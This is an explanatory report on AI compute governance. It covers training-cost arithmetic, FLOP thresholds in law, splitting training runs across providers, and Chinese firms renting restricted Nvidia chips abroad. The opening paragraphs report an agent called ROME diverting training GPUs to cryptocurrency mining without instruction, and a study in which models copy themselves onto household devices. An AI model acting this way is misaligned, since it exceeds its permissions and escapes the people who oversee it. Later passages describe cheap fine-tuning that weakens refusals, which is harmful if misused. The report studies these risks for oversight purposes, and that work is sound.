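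An agent might be able to run on household devices instead of rented computers, and identity checks by cloud providers would not stop this. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In their simplified tests, the stronger models could complete the whole process of copying themselves to new devices. Small models, the ones that could run on such devices, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, think small models may be only months away from completing the whole process.

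In one reported case, an AI agent used computing power for a forbidden purpose without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at times when the agent was running code. According to the logs, the agent itself had started the actions behind the traffic.

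The team concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from its own training to mining cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for that. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers then tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training. The agent had misused chips the team had already given it, much as an employee might mine on a company's servers, and had not rented or stolen any new machines.

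### How victims and providers find out

An unusually large bill is the most obvious warning. A company that normally spends $5,000 a month will notice a charge of $100,000. Cloud providers can send an alert as soon as spending rises above a set level, but customers have to switch these alerts on. Johan Steyn, an AI consultant whom Tredger quotes, believes that most organisations have no real-time alerts on their AI and cloud spending. A delay matters more than it did with mining, which usually runs up charges gradually. In the case of the 500,000 requests, an alert that arrived an hour late could have cost about $125,000. A spending cap is safer because it stops the charges even if nobody reads the alert.

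Network traffic can also reveal mining, because the machines have to send their results somewhere, often to a known pool. Alibaba's firewall detected ROME's activity this way. The method isn't certain to work, as Lang found that TeamTNT had begun to send its traffic through its own servers, which made the mining harder to recognise.

A sudden change in how an account is used can also be a sign of theft. A small accounting firm that suddenly asks for a hundred GPUs has probably lost control of its account. Tredger also quotes Allan Juma of the security company ESET, who gives the example of a South African company whose account is suddenly used from Cambodia, where it has no staff. That account has probably been stolen too. OpsMatters' *What Is LLMjacking?* (2026) points out that stolen use of AI models can be harder to spot because it blends in with a company's normal requests to the same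 models.

Theft and fraud are still easier to detect than a paying customer with a forbidden purpose. When someone hijacks an account, the real owner knows what the company normally does and has a strong financial reason to complain. When a fraudster opens an account under a false name, there is no such owner to notice, which helps explain how Parks lasted for eight months, but the unpaid bills eventually attract attention. A customer who pays on time and uses a steady number of machines raises neither alarm, so the provider would have to infer the purpose from outside signs such as power use and network traffic.

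## How large an AI model can be trained on rented chips?

A customer who pays on time and runs a steady number of machines may be training an AI model. How easily a provider could notice depends largely on the size of the job, which can range from a few hundred to tens of millions of chip-hours. Two short formulas give a good estimate of that size.

### The arithmetic of training

A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine what it produces. During training, a program feeds the model text cut into tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The amount of computing this takes is roughly

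C = 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works out how to change it. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models N counts only the active parameters, as *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, explains.

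The time a run takes is

t = C / (n × p × u)

where t is the time in seconds, n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so u is usually well below one half. The rental bill is the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly price.

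### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for a large model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from general text, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about 35% of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, or 17% of its peak for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work.

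Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The company says this covers only the final run, not earlier research and experiments, so a newcomer would have to spend a good deal more to get the same result.

The figures are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made an outside estimate for the model using its own formulas and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, both within about 12% of the values above. Its cost estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing.

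### Two models from 2026

Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained its Trinity Large model on rented-style infrastructure: 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, in clusters that an outside company, Prime Intellect, managed. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, and The Decoder reports that training took 33 days. The calculation goes as follows:

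- 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- 2,048 chips running for 33 days make 1.62 million chip-hours.
- Each chip therefore averaged 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about a tenth of its peak.

The B300 is more than twice as fast as the H800 on paper, but it did less useful arithmetic per hour here. One likely reason is that a model with few active parameters spends more of its time moving data. A faster chip does not shorten every run in proportion to its peak speed.

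Rental prices for AI chips vary. The GPU costs in *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a paper from October, work out to $2.50 per chip per hour. The newest chips usually cost more, so $2.50 to $5 is a reasonable range to assume. At those prices, Trinity Large would have cost $4.1 million to $8.1 million to train. The Decoder puts the cost of the whole project at about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised, but that figure also includes three smaller models, salaries and data.

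*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how the formula can miss a large part of the computation. Beam, released in November by the American company Reflection, has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, pretraining would take about 2.3 million chip-hours.

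Reflection then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This stage ran on 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7.1 million chip-hours. Renting the chips for that long would cost $18 million to $35 million, around three times the estimate for pretraining.

This is a recent change. DeepSeek-V3 used only 5,000 chip-hours for all training after pretraining and the extension to longer texts. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 258,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for the Chinese model MiniMax-M1. Chip-hours somewhat overstate the growth in FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while a model is generating its attempts. Still, a regulator who applied the first formula to Beam's pretraining would probably miss most of the machine time that Reflection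 used.

### What size thresholds exist

Several laws and proposals attach duties to training runs above a certain number of FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main ones:

- The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- California's SB 53 requires developers who use more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents.
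- A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.
- Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement in 2025 that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23.

The first three impose duties on developers and do not forbid large runs. A company that trains a huge model and meets its duties has misused nothing. (The US rule of November 2026 sets its threshold, 12 million in total processing performance, on the chips and not on the run.)

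The table compares four jobs with these thresholds. The second and fourth rows assume 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. DeepSeek-V3, Trinity Large and two other models in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Olmo 3.1 and Apertus) achieved between 2.3 and 3.4 × 10^14, so real bills for those rows could be up to about 75% higher.

| Job | FLOP | Chips and time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a model with 8 billion parameters | under 10^21 | 8 chips, 38 hours | $770–1,500 |
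| Training a specialised model of 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 64 chips, 45 days | $174,000–347,000 |
| Training Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 chips, 33 days | $4.1–8.1 million |
| Training a model the size of GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 20,000 chips, 95 days | $115–229 million |

### Altering an existing model

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Developers often train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals or make the model better at a harmful task.

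Fine-tuning for a harmful purpose uses the same calculations as fine-tuning for a good one, so ordinary projects are a fair guide to the cost. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports training existing models to reason more efficiently on one machine with eight H100s. This took about 9 hours for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 38 hours for one with 8 billion. The longer run used 307 chip-hours, which would cost about $770 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Weakening a model's refusals should usually take less computing, since the model does not have to learn a new skill.

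Larger changes cost more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 1,350 chip-hours for adapting a 9-billion-parameter model to Southeast Asian languages, and about 76,000 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Those come to $3,400 and $190,000. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 chip-hours, or $133,000, for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the released model. Memory also matters for the largest models. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.78 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it fills 1.4 terabytes, more than two machines with eight H100s each can hold.

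The $770 job falls below every threshold on the list. It uses at most about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, over 200 times less than the fine-tuning limit that Scher and colleagues proposed and over 20,000 times less than the EU's threshold. Someone can spend a few hundred dollars to make a harmful version of a model that somebody else spent millions to train, so the size of the last run is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do.

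### Training a specialised model

A specialised model learns from one kind of data, such as cell images or protein sequences. It needs less computing than a general language model because it has less to learn. Two ordinary research projects from 2026 give an idea of how much computing is involved.

*The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) reports 309 attempts to train models on images of living cells. These took 17,506 chip-hours, an average of 57 each, and would have cost about $44,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which trained models on brain scans, used about 10,300 chip-hours, or about $26,000 at the same rate. Both projects relied partly or wholly on older chips, which rent for less. A team with 64 chips could have finished either project in under two weeks.

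Neither would have reached 10^23 FLOP, even with all the attempts added together. The executive order's lower threshold would not have applied either, because images and brain scans are not biological sequences. Biosecurity experts worry more about models of DNA and proteins, which vary widely in size. Renting chips for a run of 10^23 FLOP, the size of the threshold, costs roughly $174,000, which a university department or a small company could pay. The order is no longer in force, and the lowest legal threshold now on the list is the EU's, which is a hundred times higher and was written for general-purpose models.

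Small language models can be trained without AI chips. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes, according to its title, a model trained on RTX 5090 gaming cards for no more than $5,090. Training took about 22,500 card-hours, at a cost of at most 23 cents each. Quotas and export controls aimed at AI chips have little effect on this kind of work.

### Training a frontier model

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, now seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so outsiders must estimate it. Rahman cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The best models of late 2026 may well have used more.

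At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, a run of GPT-5's size takes about 46 million chip-hours. The renter cannot easily use fewer chips by training for longer. Rahman cites a calculation that, at current rates of progress, a run should last no more than about four and a half months. If it lasted longer, a competitor who started later with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget would finish with a better model. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in four and a half months takes about 21,000 chips. Someone who wants only a model as good as last year's could use fewer chips and train for longer.

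Clusters of that size also need constant attention. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. A provider's engineers would be in regular contact with a customer running such a job and would know it was a very large AI project, though they might be wrong about who was behind it.

Even so, some models of this class fall below at least one threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 is well above the EU's threshold but below California's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold. That figure excludes reinforcement learning and other later stages, so whether the model exceeds the threshold probably depends on what the regulator counts.

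### Can a run be divided among several sites?

The chips in an ordinary training run pool their updates after every step, so if the run were spread over several ordinary data centres or providers, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for updates.

Low-communication training reduces the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. The best-known family of methods is DiLoCo. If the sites average every 50 steps instead of every step, they exchange a fiftieth as much data. They can also compress what they send. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-number model on a one-gigabit connection, averaging every 50 steps cuts the total transfer time from two and a half years to about 18 days, and also compressing the data about 150-fold cuts it to three hours.

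The price is a possible loss of quality, because the copies drift apart between averages and compression makes each update slightly inaccurate. So far, the measured losses are small:

- In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team that includes Google researchers presented a version in which a slow or failed site does not hold up the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test with a 12-billion-parameter model spread over four regions of the United States, on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and matched the quality of training in one data centre.
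- *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports on a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet on about a trillion tokens. It answered 61% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 33% for an earlier internet-trained model with 10 billion parameters.
- Covenant-72B, from 2026, is the largest published run of the DiLoCo type that Rahman found, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023, with substantially fewer training tokens.

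The 12-billion-parameter test is the most direct evidence on quality because it compared the two ways of training. The Covenant result is harder to interpret because training data improved a great deal after 2023. A run in a single data centre with the same data might have done better still.

Larger models also seem to suit these methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes experiments in which low-communication training beat ordinary training in some settings and became more effective as models grew. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposed a version for models with more than 100 billion parameters. But nobody has published a divided run near the frontier. Covenant-72B used only about a seventh of the computing that DeepSeek-V3 did, and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

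### Does dividing a run defeat oversight?

Someone could split a large training run into pieces, each too small to attract attention. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that workload classification, which infers a job's type from outside signs, becomes less accurate when training is spread across providers. Each provider's records also cover only its own machines. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the computing totals that developers report.

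Rahman goes further, arguing that developers could get around every existing or proposed threshold by dividing a run. The argument rests on a simulation whose main settings come from experiments with models of no more than 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Its results for larger runs are extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large. Even if those results are right, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP makes the hardware more than a hundred times as expensive in the simulation, compared with roughly ten times in a single cluster. Rahman accepts that the extra cost is unattractive at present, but thinks developers might pay it if regulation blocked the easier route.

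Rahman's scenario also concerns a developer who owns the chips and hides them from a government. A renter has a harder time hiding, because every provider involved knows how many chips the account uses and bills for them. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, as Ansari describes it, providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when it reached set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

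Suppose a customer splits a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among five providers. The run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so each provider supplies about 1.4 million, nearly as many as Trinity Large used. A warning set at 10% of the threshold would go off at all five. With fifty providers it would go off at none of them, but the customer would have to negotiate fifty contracts and keep fifty sets of machines working together, and many more people might ask questions. The providers would notice the total only if they shared their records and the customer used the same name everywhere. Sharing records would be difficult because providers compete with each other and treat their customer lists as confidential.

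For now, customers seem unlikely to hide a frontier training run by splitting it among providers. Splitting a run of 10^26 FLOP would be expensive and hard to manage, nobody has shown that it works at that scale, and it would leave billing records at every provider. Splitting is more plausible at around 10^24 FLOP. Published experiments come within a factor of about two of that size, the extra cost is modest, and each piece could look like an ordinary research project. But no law now in force sets a threshold that low for general-purpose models, so a customer has little reason to hide the size of such a run. Customers who are barred from renting at all have the most to gain from splitting it. To detect them, a provider needs to know who its customers are, and counting FLOP would not help much.

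### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, through better data, designs and training methods. Rahman cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that these improvements make pretraining about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in one year and 3.7 × 10^23 in three.

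The computing power that chips provide per dollar also grows by about 37% a year, according to another estimate that Rahman uses. If rental prices followed, the two trends together would cut the cost of reaching a given ability by about three quarters each year. A run that costs $17 million now would cost around $250,000 in three years. Both rates are averages from past data and may not continue.

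*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes two models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, while the other is a mixture of experts that uses fewer than 5 billion. By the first formula, the runs took 4.3 × 10^24 and 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP respectively. The mixture of experts equalled the other model or came within a few points of it on every test, with about a seventh of the computing. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would ban the first run and allow the second.

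DeepSeek made a similar gain within a few months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model, before its final stages of training, was comparable to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. It activates at most 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half of V4-Pro's total and well below the EU's threshold, which V4-Pro almost reached.

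Developers often use such gains to build stronger models instead of cheaper ones. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Kimi K3 uses computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as Moonshot's previous model, K2. It also has 104 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. A model of that size passes 10^25 FLOP after training on 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as V4-Pro trained on.

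A fixed threshold therefore develops two problems over time. It covers more and more models because developers keep increasing the size of their training runs, and many of those models are no longer exceptional. It also misses models with abilities that once required a run above the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. A higher threshold would spare ordinary developers some paperwork, but it would miss more of these capable models. The AI Act allows changes to the threshold but gives no formula for them.

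The formula 6 × N × D also leaves out the large amount of computing needed to produce synthetic text, which other models write or rewrite before training starts. The K2-Horizon team used about 10 trillion tokens of such text. Ansari mentions distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's answers, as another way a small training run can benefit from a much larger one.

Lowering the threshold every year to keep pace with improving algorithms would deal with the first kind of escape, but it would place a growing burden on everyone else. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover any project with about $174,000 to spend on chips, including a good deal of university research. A threshold low enough to catch the $770 fine-tuning job would cover almost everyone who adapts an AI model for their own work.

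## How have Chinese companies and military bodies rented chips they may not buy?

Renting may be the only lawful way for a company headquartered in China to use the best AI chips, because the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Until November 2026, such a company could generally use these chips over the internet, and some leading Chinese AI developers came to depend on this access.

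### How offshore rental works

The usual arrangement, which TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes in outline, has four steps:

1. A company outside China buys servers fitted with Nvidia's AI chips.
2. It installs them in a third country, such as Malaysia or Thailand. It often rents the space, power and cooling from a landlord that owns the data centre.
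3. A Chinese AI developer signs a contract to use the chips, usually for months or years.
4. The developer's engineers send in their data and programs, run the training and download the finished model.

The chips stay outside China, but a customer there can easily download the model trained on them. At one gigabit per second, downloading the 1.4 terabytes of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take a little over three hours.

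Chinese companies have also obtained US chips in other ways, which news reports often confuse with renting. The methods differ in who owns the chips and where the chips are.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Location | US position before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a foreign provider | A company not headquartered in China | Outside China | Generally lawful |
| Buying through an overseas subsidiary | A Chinese group | Outside China | Licence needed since 2023, according to BIS |
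| Smuggling | Anyone | Inside China | Illegal |

The second arrangement caused confusion for about a year. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce a broader set of chip rules, and some people concluded that Chinese groups could now buy chips freely through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, reports that BIS then issued guidance that they could not. By that time, a source in the chip trade told Reuters, hundreds of thousands of chips had been obtained this way. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using them.

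The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rented.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to a Reuters report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*.

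In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. About a week later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking US export rules. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Chinese companies to buy. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia replied to requests for comment.

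Kratsios made two claims with different legal consequences. Someone probably broke the export rules if Moonshot acquired the servers without a licence, but probably nobody did if it only rented time on another company's servers in Thailand. His use of "likely" suggests that he was inferring what Moonshot used the Thai chips for.

Training a model of K3's size probably required more than 10^25 FLOP, which 4,800 chips would take about two months to perform. Moonshot must therefore have had a large cluster somewhere.

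Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported at the end of July that Moonshot was seeking extra Blackwell capacity for a much larger model. By early November it was looking in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a CNBC report that Moonshot was in talks with at least one data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips. It mainly wanted the chips for inference (running a finished model for its users), but had also asked about training. A cluster of 8,000 chips could supply 10^25 FLOP in about 36 days. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, noted that such a lease was still legal.

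Moonshot may also have rented restricted chips inside China. Bloomberg saw financing documents for an August 2026 deal covering 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports a price of $64.8 million, or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was 350% above the going rate in the United States. The servers' owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

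Moonshot disputes the documents and denies having any business relationship with the owner. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export licence. Even if the documents are accurate, Kimi K3 could not have been trained on these servers, because the deal came after its release. The servers would also have too few chips, since 256 chips, at eight per server, would need about three years to supply 10^25 FLOP.

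If Bloomberg's estimate is right, a Chinese customer was willing to pay four and a half times the US rate for chips inside China, where no foreign provider could cut off access. Renting offshore at ordinary prices would have been much cheaper.

### The BIS review of August 2026

A few days after Kratsios made his accusation, the enforcement arm of BIS began to review how Chinese AI companies were getting access to Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were drawing up two lists, one of countries with black markets that move chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely.

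The second list was an odd task for enforcement officers because they were investigating legal activity. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate that activity, since Congress had built the bureau's powers around the movement of physical goods. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved its own draft rules, including one to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The government had also allowed exports to China of the H200, an older but still fairly advanced Nvidia chip, even as officials looked for ways to stop China from renting better ones.

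### Alibaba, ByteDance and the data centres of Southeast Asia

Some Chinese companies use foreign data centres more than Moonshot does. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. At least 29, about a third, came from companies with Chinese customers or partial Chinese ownership. The customers include Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. American banks, hedge funds and state pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in China-linked companies that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

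These figures show that the business was large and fairly open, but they do not measure how much computing Chinese companies used. A data centre counts towards the 29 even if its Chinese customer rents only a small part of it, and some of its computers may not contain restricted chips.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The data centre belongs to the Malaysian group YTL. Its power company denies helping China to obtain Nvidia chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). The report and the denial could both be true, because the chips would not have gone to China and operating them in Malaysia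 for a Chinese customer was generally lawful at the time.

### Megaspeed

Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed International, a neocloud in Singapore that began as a spin-off from a Chinese games company. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia gave it a seal of approval within four days, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Megaspeed's business was renting out chips offshore, mostly to large Chinese technology companies.

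The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that internal records that Reuters reviewed show about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, appears often in the records. It put down billions of dollars in refundable deposits and signed agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity until 2028. Cheong and Liang (2026) had already traced a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*.

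Deposits that large make renting hard to distinguish from buying. If Apex had bought the chips itself, it would have needed a licence from BIS because its parent company is Chinese. If Megaspeed bought them with the help of Apex's deposits and then reserved them for Alibaba, the practical result would be similar, but Alibaba would formally be only a tenant. Such an arrangement makes it easy to satisfy a rule that depends on who owns the chips.

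More seriously, US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. They began investigating in 2024, and in June 2025 they checked the company on site and interviewed Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would become involved in diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS did not say that any diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

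Politics also affected the timing. Members of Congress demanded to know why BIS had not acted sooner.

Singapore has been investigating the same question since February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), several companies bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police want to know whether someone then sent the servers elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They asked the American server maker Supermicro for information but received only limited cooperation.

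In February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. They did not investigate her for espionage. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The company said in December 2025 that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to a statement excerpted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to count all its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according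 to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Counting Megaspeed's chips would help a lot if the investigators can compare the total with Nvidia's and Supermicro's sales records. If Megaspeed bought far more chips than it can now show, it will have to explain where the rest went. If the numbers match, the suspicion of smuggling becomes much weaker. Earlier inspections may have been less thorough, and a visit to one data centre would not reveal chips missing from another.

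Bloomberg has also reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. These chips are in China, so this is not offshore rental. Huang's link to the data centre does not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed.

So far, there is strong evidence that Megaspeed rented large amounts of computing to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful, but only suspicion that it smuggled chips. Its landlords have started to stop doing business with it anyway. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that one of them, DayOne, decided to end its contracts after the blacklisting.

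### Universities, state institutes and the military

Purchasing notices from Chinese state bodies are the most direct evidence that they sought US cloud services. In August 2024 Reuters, citing more than 50 public tender documents, reported that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named AWS, though they dealt with Chinese intermediaries rather than Amazon. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account to use Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned a purchase of similar size but told Reuters it had not completed it.

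The sums are small. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $28,000 would pay for about 11,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. That is enough to fine-tune a medium-sized model or run a modest scientific study.

Such documents prove that an institution wanted a service and show roughly what it expected to pay. They do not prove that it bought anything, as Zhejiang Lab's case illustrates. They also rarely establish what the chips were for or whether the American provider knew who the final customer was. A public university may do both civilian and defence research, and could use the computing time it buys for either.

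The evidence on weapons research concerns chips that a laboratory bought rather than rented. In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020, although the US had blacklisted it in 1997. The laboratory got them from resellers in China. Many went to a group that studies computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of how gases and liquids move, which is useful for modelling nuclear explosions but also has many peaceful uses. The chips were common models used in data centres and personal computers, so a limit on renting AI chips abroad would not have stopped these purchases.

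A weapons laboratory also has a good reason not to rent abroad, because it would have to put secret data on machines that a foreign company controls and a foreign government might be able to inspect. Less secret work, such as adapting an open-weight language model for military planning, would carry less risk.

Alibaba indirectly links rented chips to the Chinese military. According to Faisal's summary of the New York Times analysis, the company helped found an AI laboratory with military ties. The laboratory's researchers have studied how to automate cyberattacks and have simulated war games. This gives the US government a reason to worry about who else benefits when Alibaba rents chips, but it does not show that the laboratory ran its war games on chips in Malaysia. If Alibaba trains a general-purpose model abroad, anyone it shares the model with, including the military, can use it in China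 without renting anything.

### How much did they rent, and what would they lose?

There seems to be no public total for the chips that Chinese companies have rented abroad, but the Megaspeed figures allow a rough estimate. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, the $13.3 billion in those figures would buy about 266,000 chips. The true number is probably much lower, because the $13.3 billion includes deposits, loans and linked transactions that may involve the same hardware.

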